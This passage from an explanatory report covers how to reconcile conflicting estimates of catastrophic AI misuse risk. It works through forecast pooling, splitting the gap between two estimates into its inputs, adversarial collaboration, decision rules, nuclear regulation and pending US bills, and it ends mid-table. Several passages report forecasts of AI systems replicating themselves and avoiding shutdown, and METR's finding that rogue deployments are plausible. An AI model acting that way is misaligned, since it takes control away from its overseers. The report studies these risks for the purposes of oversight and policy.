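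LEAP's experts think rapid progress makes a catastrophe several times as likely, and they have repeatedly expected progress to be slower than it was. By their own reasoning, their unconditional estimates are probably too low. One reason for caution about this conclusion is that forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory trial. They may tend to underestimate AI's test scores but overestimate what people can do with AI.

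Outside AI, forecasters' accuracy varies by subject. The tournament's participants were too optimistic about the cost of green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a much larger analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. According to the article, the forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

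### Combining the estimates

Suppose the panel has five members, and they put the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack caused by the developer's model at 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 1% and 5%. The tolerance in the worked example is 0.5%, or 1 in 200. There are three common ways to pool the estimates:

| Method | Calculation | Result | Within the tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Middle estimate | 0.2% | Yes |
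| Geometric mean | (0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 1 × 5)^(1/5) | about 0.35% | Yes |
| Arithmetic mean | (0.05 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 1 + 5) ÷ 5 | 1.27% | No |

The same five answers would let the developer release its model under two of the methods and stop it under the other.

One careless or dishonest member can hardly affect the median. If the highest answer were 50% instead of 5%, the median would still be 0.2%. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of the tournament's short-run forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. That doesn't show that the median works for tiny probabilities. It can also jump when there are so few members, since a sixth who said 1% would raise it to 0.6%, which is above the tolerance.

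The geometric mean makes sense if members' errors are multiplicative, so that each estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. These errors cancel when the estimates are multiplied together. They don't cancel in the arithmetic mean, because an estimate ten times too high raises it far more than one ten times too low reduces it. But the geometric mean is very sensitive to tiny estimates. If the lowest estimate had been 0.0001%, the geometric mean would fall to 0.1%, and a single estimate of zero would make it zero.

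The case for the arithmetic mean rests on a different assumption, that only one member understands the risk correctly and we have no idea which one. There is then a one in five chance that the risk is really 5%, a one in five chance that it is 1%, and so on. The overall chance of an attack is the average, 1.27%. The drawback is that one person's 5% accounts for almost four-fifths of that average.

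So the right method depends on why the members disagree. If they have the same view of the problem and are guessing at numbers, the median or the geometric mean is reasonable. But if the member who said 5% thinks the safeguards don't work and the others think they do, the geometric mean would mostly hide a one in five chance that the yearly risk is really 5%, ten times the tolerance. The arithmetic mean is therefore probably the better default for a decision about release. The organiser should publish all five answers and fix the rule in advance, since otherwise the developer will argue for the median and its critics for the mean.

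### What a panel can add to a developer's figure

The main advantage of a panel is that its members need not have a commercial stake in the answer, but that doesn't guarantee they will be more accurate. In Todd's comparison, AI company leaders slightly overestimated progress, while superforecasters underestimated it by much more. The leaders had a reason to exaggerate, but they also knew what was happening inside their companies.

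In the worked example, a panel without inside information could only guess whether the two safeguards fail together, and so whether 2% or 10% of attempts get through. It would be at less of a disadvantage in estimating the number of attempts, because the developer doesn't know attackers' plans either. A checker might therefore use a panel's estimate for that number and the developer's test results for the safeguards.

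A more basic objection is that forecasters get no useful feedback on rare events. If one forecaster says 0.1% a year and another says 2%, the one who said 0.1% will get the better score in 98 years out of 100 even if 2% is exactly right. To get around this, the institute has tried rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts, which produces a score immediately but could also reward conformity. It has also scored them on questions that resolve soon, but found no correlation in the tournament between short-run accuracy and views on long-term risk. In the laboratory study, the 15 most accurate forecasters initially put the outbreak risk at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone, a small difference given how widely the estimates ranged. Short-term scores can improve a panel's estimates of the inputs, but so far they are little help in deciding whom to believe about the final risk.

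Estimates of small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the probability of extinction in odds, like "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker for experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such numbers, but even a much weaker effect could move an estimate from one side of a risk tolerance to the other. An organiser could ask for each estimate in both formats and return any pair that doesn't match to the forecaster.

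The choice of panel members can largely determine the result. About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts also dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in such risks. Recruiting AI researchers from outside that circle raises a different problem, because *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Unfamiliarity with the arguments may explain their lower concern, or they may have found the arguments unconvincing and so not studied them further. An organiser can recruit from several groups and report each group's answers separately, which at least shows how much the choice of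 members matters.

Conditional questions deal with some of these problems, because they let people with inside information supply what the panel lacks. Before a test team attacks both safeguards 1,000 times, the organiser could ask each panel member for two risk estimates, one assuming that about 20 attacks beat both safeguards and one assuming that about 100 do. The test result would then determine which estimate to use. Members could also predict the test result, and the organiser could score those predictions within weeks.

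The condition has to describe a cause of the risk, though, not just a sign of it. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy will do badly if the Democrats win an election. The answer might be yes only because a bad economy had helped them win. Similarly, a panel might raise its estimate after a poor test result partly because it took the result as a sign that the developer was careless in general. The higher estimate could be reasonable, but fixing the safeguards wouldn't necessarily bring it back down.

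## Finding the assumptions that separate two estimates

A panel can supply another estimate, but that doesn't explain why the developer and the reviewer in the worked example are a factor of 20 apart. To find out, someone has to compare their estimates piece by piece, in five steps:

1. Check that both figures measure the same event, over the same period and against the same baseline.
2. Put both estimates into the same structure.
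3. Work out how much of the gap comes from each input.
4. Find the question behind the largest part.
5. Agree on a test that would answer it.

### Matching definitions and structure

Two people can agree about all the evidence and still report very different figures because they count different events or cover different periods. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance of success without the model, and the developer's uplift of 0.005 raises this to 1.5%. The developer counts only the extra successes, which gives its figure of 0.001 events a year. A reviewer who accepted every input but counted all successes by attackers who got through would report 10 × 0.02 × 0.015 = 0.003. If that reviewer also gave the total for two years, the figure would be 0.006, which would look six times as high as the developer's and above the tolerance of 0.005 a year.

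The developer and the reviewer in the worked example already use the same formula. If one of them had only an overall figure, the other would need to ask how many attempts, what share getting through and how much uplift it implied. One side may also include a route to harm that the other left out. A reviewer who accepted the developer's three inputs but added 0.003 events a year for theft of the model would report 0.004 instead of 0.001. Comparing the three inputs would not explain that difference, so the comparison needs a separate line for theft, with a zero for the developer.

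*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the premises behind opposing views of AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Reviewers can use these categories as a checklist. What counts as a catastrophic attack is a definitional question, the number of attempts is a factual one, and whether the skill that defeats one safeguard also defeats the other is a causal one. How much risk is acceptable is a moral question, so it belongs in the risk tolerance. If a reviewer has rounded every input up to be safe, the two sides should undo the rounding before comparing anything.

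### Splitting the gap

The reviewer's estimate is higher by 0.019 events a year. How much of this difference comes from each input depends on which input changes first. Replacing the developer's 2% for the share getting through with the reviewer's 10% adds 0.004 if it is the first change and 0.016 if it is the last, so this input could account for 21% of the difference or 84% of it.

Logarithms solve this problem because they turn multiplication into addition:

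ln 20 = ln 2 + ln 5 + ln 2

Dividing each term on the right by ln 20 gives that input's part of the gap, whatever the order:

| Input | Developer | Reviewer | Factor | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10 | 20 | 2 | 23% |
| Share getting past both safeguards | 2% | 10% | 5 | 54% |
| Uplift | 0.005 | 0.01 | 2 | 23% |

This works only for models that multiply their inputs. If a model also adds up several routes to harm, the order matters again, and the usual remedy is to try every order and average the results. For the plain difference of 0.019, this attributes 49% of it to the share getting through and about 25% to each of the other inputs, so the ranking is the same here.

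Splitting the estimates into their inputs is useful even when the totals agree. If the reviewer had expected twice as many attempts as the developer but half the uplift, the two disagreements would have cancelled out, and new evidence about either input would have made the totals diverge.

### Testing the largest part

More than half of the gap comes from whether the safeguards fail together. This is a crux, meaning a question on which two estimators differ and whose answer would move at least one of them substantially. A test team can investigate it by collecting attacks that beat the stronger safeguard and counting how many also beat the weaker one. The developer expects 20% and the reviewer expects 100%. These are some possible results:

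| Also beat the weaker safeguard | Share getting past both | Developer's new estimate | Reviewer's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 25% | 2.5% | 0.00125 | 0.005 |
| 50% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.005 | 0.02 |

If half of them do, the estimates become 0.0025 and 0.01, and the gap between them shrinks from a factor of 20 to a factor of 4. Any other result would also shrink the gap to a factor of 4, provided both sides accept it, because they would then disagree only about attempts and uplift.

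However, removing most of the gap may not settle whether the model is acceptable. The tolerance is 0.005, and the two sides would agree that the risk is within it only if the test result was 25% or lower. At 50%, the reviewer's estimate would still be twice the tolerance, and it would fall to 0.005 only if the reviewer accepted the developer's figure for either attempts or uplift. The two sides should work this out before paying for the test, since they may need to investigate a second input.

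They should also agree in advance who will carry out the attacks, what counts as beating a safeguard and how many attacks are enough. Otherwise, a disappointed developer can object that the testers were more skilled than real attackers. If 20 out of 40 attacks that beat the stronger safeguard also beat the weaker one, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, which is narrow enough to rule out both original assumptions. The test would take about 400 attacks in all.

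Before anyone runs the test, asking each side for the probability of each result can reveal an inconsistency. A side's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates it would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely it thinks each result is. If the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the safeguards always fail together, and otherwise assumes they fail independently, its estimate should already be 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0014.

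### Sceptics and worriers about AI extinction

Cruxes are harder to find when people disagree about what a test result would mean. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover) and 11 who were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

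Over eight weeks, participants read background material, argued online and held moderated one-to-one calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, report these medians:

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of catastrophe at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe at the end | 0.12% | 20% |

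The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only about 7% on a logarithmic scale. Much of that change came from something other than persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited the growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public. One sceptic raised and then lowered their estimate, partly because they had reread the definition of a catastrophe. Another had mistyped their first answer.

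Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem. But the institute had picked people who disagreed strongly and argued well, and many had presumably already thought about the strongest objections, so they may have been harder to persuade than most forecasters.

### Scoring possible cruxes

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 cruxes, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four questions. For each, they estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and the chance of catastrophe if it was.

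The researchers then scored each question by how much its answer should change a person's estimate, on average. In their notation, U is the catastrophe and C is a yes to the question:

value of information = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

D measures how far the new estimate q is from the old estimate p:

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who sees a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If AI does this, her estimate of catastrophe will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. With base-10 logarithms, the question of whether AI will do this scores 0.0045. That is about 2% of 0.217, the score for learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. That percentage was typical of the concerned group's better questions.

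This score favours questions whose answers are both uncertain and important. The median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030, but they gave this only a 0.25% chance, so the question scored almost nothing. Low estimates also limit the score. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance of ever moving to 1% or above without contradicting themselves. The same limit applies to a developer that reports a risk of 1 in 1,000, which is another reason to look for cruxes about the inputs instead of the total.

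A second score measures how much closer two people should be once they know the answer. The best question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a test. For the pair with the median score, the estimates were:

| | Sceptic | Concerned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
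| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If the answer is no | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Combining the pair's forecasts gives about a 22% chance of a yes, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points, only one point smaller than before. On the researchers' logarithmic measure, the reduction is 5%. The reduction comes entirely from the chance that nothing alarming happens and the concerned person lowers their estimate, since a yes would push the pair further apart.

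For each group, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would update a lot if three of five named AI alignment researchers halved their risk estimates, but the median sceptic wouldn't update at all, so learning the answer would, in expectation, widen the gap for the median pair by about 10%. A developer and a reviewer could make the same mistake by agreeing to let an expert settle a question when only one of them trusts the expert.

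These scores are rough. Concerned participants' median estimate after the two disasters was 37% in the ten-minute exercise but 17% when they spent an hour on the question. They also mostly expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several lowered their estimates because of policy news during the project.

### What has happened since

Most of the questions are still unresolved, and the institute doesn't seem to have gone back to the same 22 people. Some of the answers wouldn't be very informative anyway. One question was whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list, or the Collatz conjecture.

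The sceptics thought this achievement more likely than the concerned group did, at 20% against 10%. But by the participants' forecasts, the median estimates would still be 0.12% and 20% if it happened, so the question scored almost nothing as a crux.

The METR question is closer to a yes than it was in 2023. METR's pilot report found small rogue deployments plausible, but a yes also requires models to avoid being shut down.

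### Disagreement about the longer run

Rosenberg and colleagues found much more agreement when they asked about the next thousand years and counted other harms alongside extinction, such as AI halving the human population or making people's lives very bad. The concerned group's median estimate was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

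The researchers inferred that the groups differ partly over when things will go wrong. They also found that the groups disagree about whether AI systems will develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

The longer time horizon seems to explain less of the narrowing than the headline comparison suggests. For the broader set of harms before 2100, the medians were 35% and 7.6%, a ratio of 4.6, compared with about 167 for existential catastrophe. On a logarithmic scale, counting more kinds of harm accounts for roughly three-quarters of the narrowing and looking further ahead accounts for the rest, if we make the changes in that order. The groups still differed by a factor of 800 on the probability that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100. They agree more on the broader question partly because it gives less weight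 to this scenario, which they disagree about most.

### Why some gaps don't close

*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a result by the mathematician Robert Aumann. Two perfectly rational people must have identical estimates if they started with the same prior probabilities and if their priors, rationality and current estimates are all common knowledge between them. But people rarely start with the same priors, and it is hard to be sure that the other side's stated estimate is honest.

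Suppose the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its risk model omits a serious route to harm, and the reviewer thinks there is an 80% chance. Then an incident occurs that is ten times as likely if such a route exists. The developer should raise its estimate to 34% and the reviewer to 98%. Both have updated correctly, and they still disagree. After a second, independent incident of the same kind, their estimates would be 84% and nearly 100%. Enough evidence would make their estimates converge, but people assessing catastrophic risks can't wait for a long series of incidents.

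People also choose different cases for comparison. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Neither comparison is obviously right, but people can check the facts behind both. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that the record of humans driving related species to extinction was less bleak than they had thought. A developer and a reviewer could each list their comparison cases and say what they would conclude from the other's list.

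A third obstacle is the burden of proof. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Some concerned participants replied that many things would have to go right for it to survive. If either outcome requires ten independent steps, each 80% likely, its probability is about 11%. Each side can therefore make the outcome it doubts look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Before multiplying, both sides should check whether the steps are independent and whether there is another way to reach the same outcome.

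### Kahneman's model for working with an opponent

Daniel Kahneman promoted adversarial collaboration as a way for scientists to handle such disputes without publishing attacks on each other. In an adversarial collaboration, scientists with opposing views jointly design decisive tests (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*). Kahneman took part in several, including one on regret, published in 1998, and one on loss aversion, published in 2005.

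*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and the rest said it was complicated. None thought the results favoured the other side. Even so, 27 of the 29 would do it again, nine of them with reservations. Most thought the work was better than their other research, and serious conflict was rare.

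The record is probably worse than this. The researchers contacted 87 people but got no replies from those who had started a collaboration but not finished it. The participants were also judging their own work.

For checking risk figures, the most useful feature of adversarial collaboration seems to be that opponents make each other justify choices they would otherwise not notice. One participant learned that a decision in their own analysis had partly caused a drastic contradiction with an existing model. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right debate* (Bowes, 2025) reports a test of three rival hypotheses about political ideology and how people update their beliefs, using studies of 6,181 people. The title of an earlier version ended with "The Answer Depends on the Question".

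Needing both sides to agree on a test can also lead them to choose a less relevant one. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from an adversarial collaboration between theories of consciousness, warns that looking for tests on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to peripheral tests. In the worked example, the two sides might easily agree to measure each safeguard's separate failure rate more precisely. But they already agree on those rates, so the result would do little to close the gap between their estimates.

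An AI developer and a reviewer are also less equal than two professors, because the developer holds most of the evidence and can release its model while the argument continues. They therefore need a deadline and a neutral arbiter whom both trust. The scholars in Isch and colleagues' study also recommended an arbiter, as well as a written agreement before the work starts and thorough records throughout. One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which, and a developer and a reviewer could ask theirs to score the attacks blind too.

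### A joint statement of disagreement

If the two sides still disagree at the deadline, they should publish a joint statement. It should contain:

- the event, period and baseline that both figures use, and the AI model they cover;
- both estimates, with ranges, and the inputs side by side;
- how much of the gap comes from each input;
- a summary of each side's case, written by the other side and approved by the side it describes;
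- the crux, the test that would answer it, and the estimate each side would give after each possible result;
- what evidence readers can't see, and which conclusions depend on it;
- any differences in priors, comparison cases or burden of proof that the test won't settle;
- who will run the test, and when both sides will revise their estimates.

In the worked example, the central paragraph could read: "We agree that the stronger safeguard fails 10% of the time and the weaker one 20%. Our estimates of how often both fail differ by a factor of five. If half of the attacks that beat the stronger safeguard also beat the weaker one, our estimates will be 0.0025 and 0.01 events a year, and we will still disagree about whether the risk is within the tolerance."

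If the two sides publish this before the test begins, it will be harder for the developer to explain away a bad result or for the reviewer to raise a new objection after a good one.

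## Deciding what to do when the figures conflict

Even with a joint statement of disagreement, someone still has to decide whether the developer may release its model. In the worked example, the developer's estimate is 0.001 events a year, the reviewer's is 0.02, and the tolerance is 0.005. Five simple rules give these results:

| Rule | Figure used | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Use the developer's figure | 0.001 | Approve |
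| Use the higher figure | 0.02 | Refuse |
| Take the geometric mean | 0.0045 | Approve |
| Take the arithmetic mean | 0.0105 | Refuse |
| Let the developer go no lower than 72.5% of the reviewer's figure | 0.0145 | Refuse |

The last rule copies the output floor for banks, using the reviewer's figure in place of the result from the standard method. The exact percentage hardly matters here, because any floor above 25% would lead to a refusal.

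### Averages and expected harm

Expected harm is the expected number of events multiplied by the harm each would do. Suppose the decision-maker thinks there is a probability w that the reviewer's figure is right, and that otherwise the developer's is. The expected number of events a year is then:

0.02w + 0.001(1 − w)

At even odds, this is the arithmetic mean, 0.0105. It equals the tolerance when w is about 21%, so a decision-maker who cares about expected harm should refuse unless they are at least 79% sure the developer is right.

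If the two sides' errors are multiplicative, as the geometric mean assumes, 0.0045 is the median, so the true rate is equally likely to be above or below it. But expected harm depends on the mean, which is higher because the rate can be much further above the median than below it. Suppose the logarithm of the true rate follows a bell curve, with a 5% chance that the rate is below 0.001 and a 5% chance that it is above 0.02. The median is 0.0045, but the mean is 0.0068, which exceeds the tolerance.

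A fair objection to the arithmetic mean is that it lets the reviewer decide the outcome almost alone. Even if the developer reported a risk of zero, the average would be 0.01, twice the tolerance. But a developer can manipulate the geometric mean more easily. Cutting its own figure from 0.001 to 0.0001 would lower the geometric mean from 0.0045 to 0.0014 but barely change the arithmetic mean.

### What each mistake costs

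Suppose a catastrophic attack does 1,000 units of harm and a year's use of the model brings 5 units of benefit. The expected harm equals the benefit at 0.005 attacks a year, which is the tolerance. If the developer is right, the expected harm is 1 unit a year, so a wrong refusal forgoes 4 units of net benefit a year. If the reviewer is right, the expected harm is 20 units a year, so a wrong approval does 15 units of net expected harm a year.

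If each side is equally likely to be right, the expected loss is 7.5 units for approving and 2 for refusing, so refusing is better. If the reviewer has only a 10% chance of being right, the expected losses are 1.5 and 3.6, so approving is better.

These results depend heavily on the size of the benefit. If it were 10 units instead of 5, a wrong refusal would lose 9 units and a wrong approval 10, so the decision-maker should refuse only if the reviewer had at least a 47% chance of being right. The tolerance would then be stricter than the break-even point. That can be justified, for example if the people an attack would hurt don't share in the benefits, but it increases the loss from wrong refusals.

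### Using the worse figure

The usual argument for using the worse figure is that a catastrophe causing mass deaths can't be undone, while a regulator can reverse a refusal the next month.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this kind of caution a formal basis in 1989, in what economists now call the maxmin rule. The decision-maker starts with a set of credible estimates, C, and works out how each option would do under the estimate that makes that option look worst. They then choose the option with the best of these worst results. In symbols, they choose the option a that maximises

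min over p in C of E_p[u(a)]

where u(a) is the value of the outcome and E_p is its average under estimate p. In the worked example, releasing the model scores 5 − 20 = −15 at worst and refusing scores 0, so the rule favours refusing. The rule itself has nothing to do with irreversibility. It suits anyone who can't settle on a single probability.

Maxmin can also favour a release, because refusing has a worst case too. Suppose that without this model, attackers might switch to a rival's model with weaker safeguards, which in the worst case would add 0.03 events a year. Refusing would then score −30, which is worse than the −15 for releasing. Any developer with competitors can make this argument, so the regulator should ask for evidence that attackers would switch.

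The main drawback of using the worse figure is that the most alarmed reviewer decides alone, so adding reviewers makes a wrong refusal more likely. If the true risk is acceptable but each reviewer has an independent 10% chance of putting it above the tolerance, the chance of a wrong refusal is 10% with one reviewer and 65% with ten.

### Weighing the figures by track record

A regulator could instead trust each side according to how accurate its past estimates have been. Neither side has a track record of predicting catastrophes, so the regulator would have to judge them on their estimates of inputs to the risk figures that someone later tested.

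Suppose the developer and reviewer have disagreed about ten inputs in the past, and tests favoured the developer on eight. Weighting their current figures 80% and 20% gives an average of 0.0048, so the model passes. If tests had favoured the developer on seven, the average would be 0.0067 and the model would fail. One past test shouldn't decide the result, and ten tests are far too few to set reliable weights, because the developer's long-run success rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

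At weights of 80% and 20%, the expected loss is 3 units for approving and 3.2 for refusing, so the two options are nearly equal. The approach should work better as the record grows, and in the meantime it gives both sides a reason to be accurate.

### Burden of proof and published reasons

Some people would leave the burden of proof on the developer, because it wants the approval and holds most of the evidence. The reviewer would then only have to raise a credible doubt, and the developer would have to answer it. In the worked example, the developer could do so by showing that no more than 25% of the attacks that beat the stronger safeguard also beat the weaker one. If the test takes three months and the developer is right, the loss from the delay is only 1 unit.

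Tests cannot settle some doubts, such as whether the risk model has left out a route to harm. A regulator that demanded proof on that point would have to refuse everything, so regulators should state in advance what evidence would be enough.

Under a more flexible rule, the regulator uses the reviewer's figure by default and must publish its reasons for any departure. For example, it might accept the reviewer's figure for uplift but explain why it preferred the developer's figures for attempts and safeguards. The estimate would then be 10 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.002, and outsiders could criticise the explanation.

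This works only if the regulator has good judgement. Suppose it overrides the reviewer 60% of the time when the reviewer is wrong and 20% of the time when the reviewer is right. If the reviewer is equally likely to be right or wrong, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.4 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 15 = 2.3 units, which is worse than the 2 units from refusing every time. If the regulator overrode the reviewer only 10% of the time when the reviewer was right, the expected loss would be 1.55 units.

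These are the expected costs of the different positions:

| Position | If the developer is right | If the reviewer is right | At a 20% chance that the reviewer is right | At a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the developer's figure, or weights of 80% and 20% | 0 | 15 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Use the worse figure | 4 | 0 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Burden of proof, with three months of testing | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
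| Published reasons, with overrides 60% and 10% of the time | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.58 | 1.55 |

The table makes the burden-of-proof rule look better than it is because it assumes that three months of testing always gives the right answer. Still, when a good test is available, waiting for its result is probably better than arguing about which average to use.

### How nuclear regulators handle uncertain estimates

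US nuclear regulators often have to decide on the basis of estimates they know are rough. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, covers changes that operators want to make to the basis on which the agency licensed their plants. The operator has to justify its methods and data, and estimate how much the change would raise the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core:

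| Increase per reactor per year | Normal response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | The agency considers the change, usually without asking for the plant's total risk |
| Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | It considers the change only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | It would not normally consider the change |

The operator compares these limits with the mean of its estimate, not the median. When experts have rival models, as they do for earthquakes, analysts sometimes give each model a probability based on how much they believe it, which amounts to taking a weighted arithmetic mean of the models' estimates.

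An acceptable mean isn't enough, though, partly because those weights are subjective. The operator should also show that reasonable alternative assumptions wouldn't significantly change the result. An alternative is reasonable if specialists broadly accept it and its technical basis is at least as sound as the original's. If the result gets worse under an alternative, the operator can add protective measures or monitor the plant more closely. In the worked example, assuming the safeguards fail together would raise the developer's estimate to 0.005, which equals the tolerance. A regulator following this approach would probably ask for extra protection before approving the release.

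The plant also has to keep adequate safety margins and several layers of protection, partly to guard against failures nobody has thought of. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says it could in theory have allowed larger increases in risk, but it chose a stricter policy because of the uncertainties and because safety problems keep emerging even in a mature industry. Both reasons apply more strongly to AI.

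The limits in the table are deliberately approximate, so the agency can use its discretion. But an operator that approves its own change doesn't have that discretion. If its figure exceeds a limit, it can't treat the limit as met, though it can send the agency more information and ask for approval. This rule seems sensible for AI developers, since they also approve many of their own decisions.

The guide is less helpful when two estimates differ by a factor of twenty. It deals mainly with small changes to familiar plants and starts from the operator's own estimate. Nuclear engineers also have an agreed standard for risk models, which AI developers and their reviewers lack.

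### Third estimates, provisional limits and automatic review

A regulator could commission a third estimate whenever the two figures are on opposite sides of the tolerance and differ by more than a set factor, such as 10. The first condition matters because a twentyfold gap between 0.00001 and 0.0002 wouldn't affect the decision if both are below the tolerance. The third team should work without seeing the first two totals.

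If the regulator then takes the median, the third team effectively decides. An estimate of 0.004 would let the model pass, and 0.006 would stop it. If the regulator takes the arithmetic mean, no third estimate would let the model pass, because the first two figures already add up to 0.021 and the three would have to total no more than 0.015. The third team would therefore be more useful if it went on to investigate why the first two estimates differ.

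While a test team investigates that question, the developer could release the model under provisional limits that keep even the reviewer's estimate within the tolerance. For example, it could restrict the model to vetted customers, which might cut the number of attempts. With the reviewer's uplift of 0.01, the test result would determine how many attempts a year are acceptable:

| Share getting past both safeguards | Attempts a year that reach the tolerance |
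|---|---|
| 10% | 5 |
| 5% | 10 |
| 2.5% | 20 |

The two sides would still have to agree on how much vetting reduces attempts. The limits also work only if the developer can enforce them, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model.

At 0.02 events a year, a three-month trial would add 0.005 expected events, which is the whole year's allowance. The trial would stay within the tolerance only if the developer withdrew the model for the other nine months. A regulator that kept renewing the trial would be accepting a risk of 0.02 events a year.

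The limits should stay in place until the test is finished, because otherwise the developer would gain by delaying it. The reviewer needs a deadline too, or it could keep the limits in place by asking for more tests.

A regulator could also require an automatic review of any estimate within a factor of two of the tolerance, in this case from 0.0025 to 0.01. Small choices of method can decide which side of a threshold such an estimate falls on, as with Anthropic's calculated speedup of 1.97 against a threshold of 2. In the worked example, the geometric mean of 0.0045 would pass but still trigger a review. US nuclear regulators similarly examine a proposed change more intensively as its risk gets closer to a limit.

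### Who can act on a conflict now

American developers still mostly decide for themselves how to respond to an unfavourable outside estimate. California's attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53, according to TechBriefly (2025), but the law mainly covers publishing safety documents, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. A developer that published both its own estimate of 0.001 and an outside estimate of 0.02, then released its model, would probably not be breaking SB 53.

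The federal government seems to have some informal influence over releases. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Hashim describes a proposed licensing system as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". But an informal arrangement gives a reviewer no right to have officials consider a conflicting estimate, and it can change without notice.

Reviewers can at least make the conflict public if their contracts let them. In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to AI companies. The signatories want companies to bring in several evaluation organisations and encourage these organisations to share how their conclusions differ from each other's and from company staff's. This would make a third estimate easier to get and help prevent a company from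 presenting one favourable review as a consensus.

Publicity alone doesn't seem to have changed much so far. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports that governments, academics and evaluation organisations had published since March 2023. It classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, and 179 of those met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

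Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of findings counted as having no response. A response counted only if the company publicly described a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly attributed it to the finding, so quiet fixes were excluded. But outsiders can't easily check a quiet fix, and they can't tell it apart from no fix.

Governments didn't do much better. The Belfer Center researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. The researchers suggest formal procedures for response, correction and follow-up, modelled on those in industries such as drugs and transport. For a risk figure, the developer could have 30 days to say publicly which of the reviewer's inputs it accepts, what it will change, and why it rejects the rest.

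### Three proposals in Congress

As of December 4, 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to let the government block a dangerous model, but none had become law. According to Hashim and colleagues, who write for the AI news site Transformer, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
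|---|---|---|---|
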